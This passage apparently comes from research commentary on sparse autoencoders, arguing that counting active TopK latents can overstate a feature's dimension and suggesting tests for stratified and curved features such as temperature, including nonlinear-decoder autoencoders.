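Counting active latents could overstate the dimension of the data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK autoencoders can exactly reconstruct data that lie along a single direction $v$. In its construction, two latents tilt to opposite sides of $v$, and their components perpendicular to $v$ cancel when their weights are equal. Two latents are then active although the data have dimension 1. A better measure is the number of independent ways the weights vary among neighboring states, which is one here because the two weights always rise and fall together.

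A text either mentions a temperature or doesn't, so the texts with and without one could form separate clusters. Testing whether strata meet would require texts in which a feature, such as formality, decreases gradually to zero. A singularity test on the original hidden states could then show whether the point where the latent switches off is also singular.

An autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder could help identify curved features, because a single latent can follow a curve. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a model and proves that, under certain conditions, its optimal solutions recover the structure of data on several manifolds. If this model used one latent for temperature where a standard autoencoder used several, the temperature feature would probably be curved.
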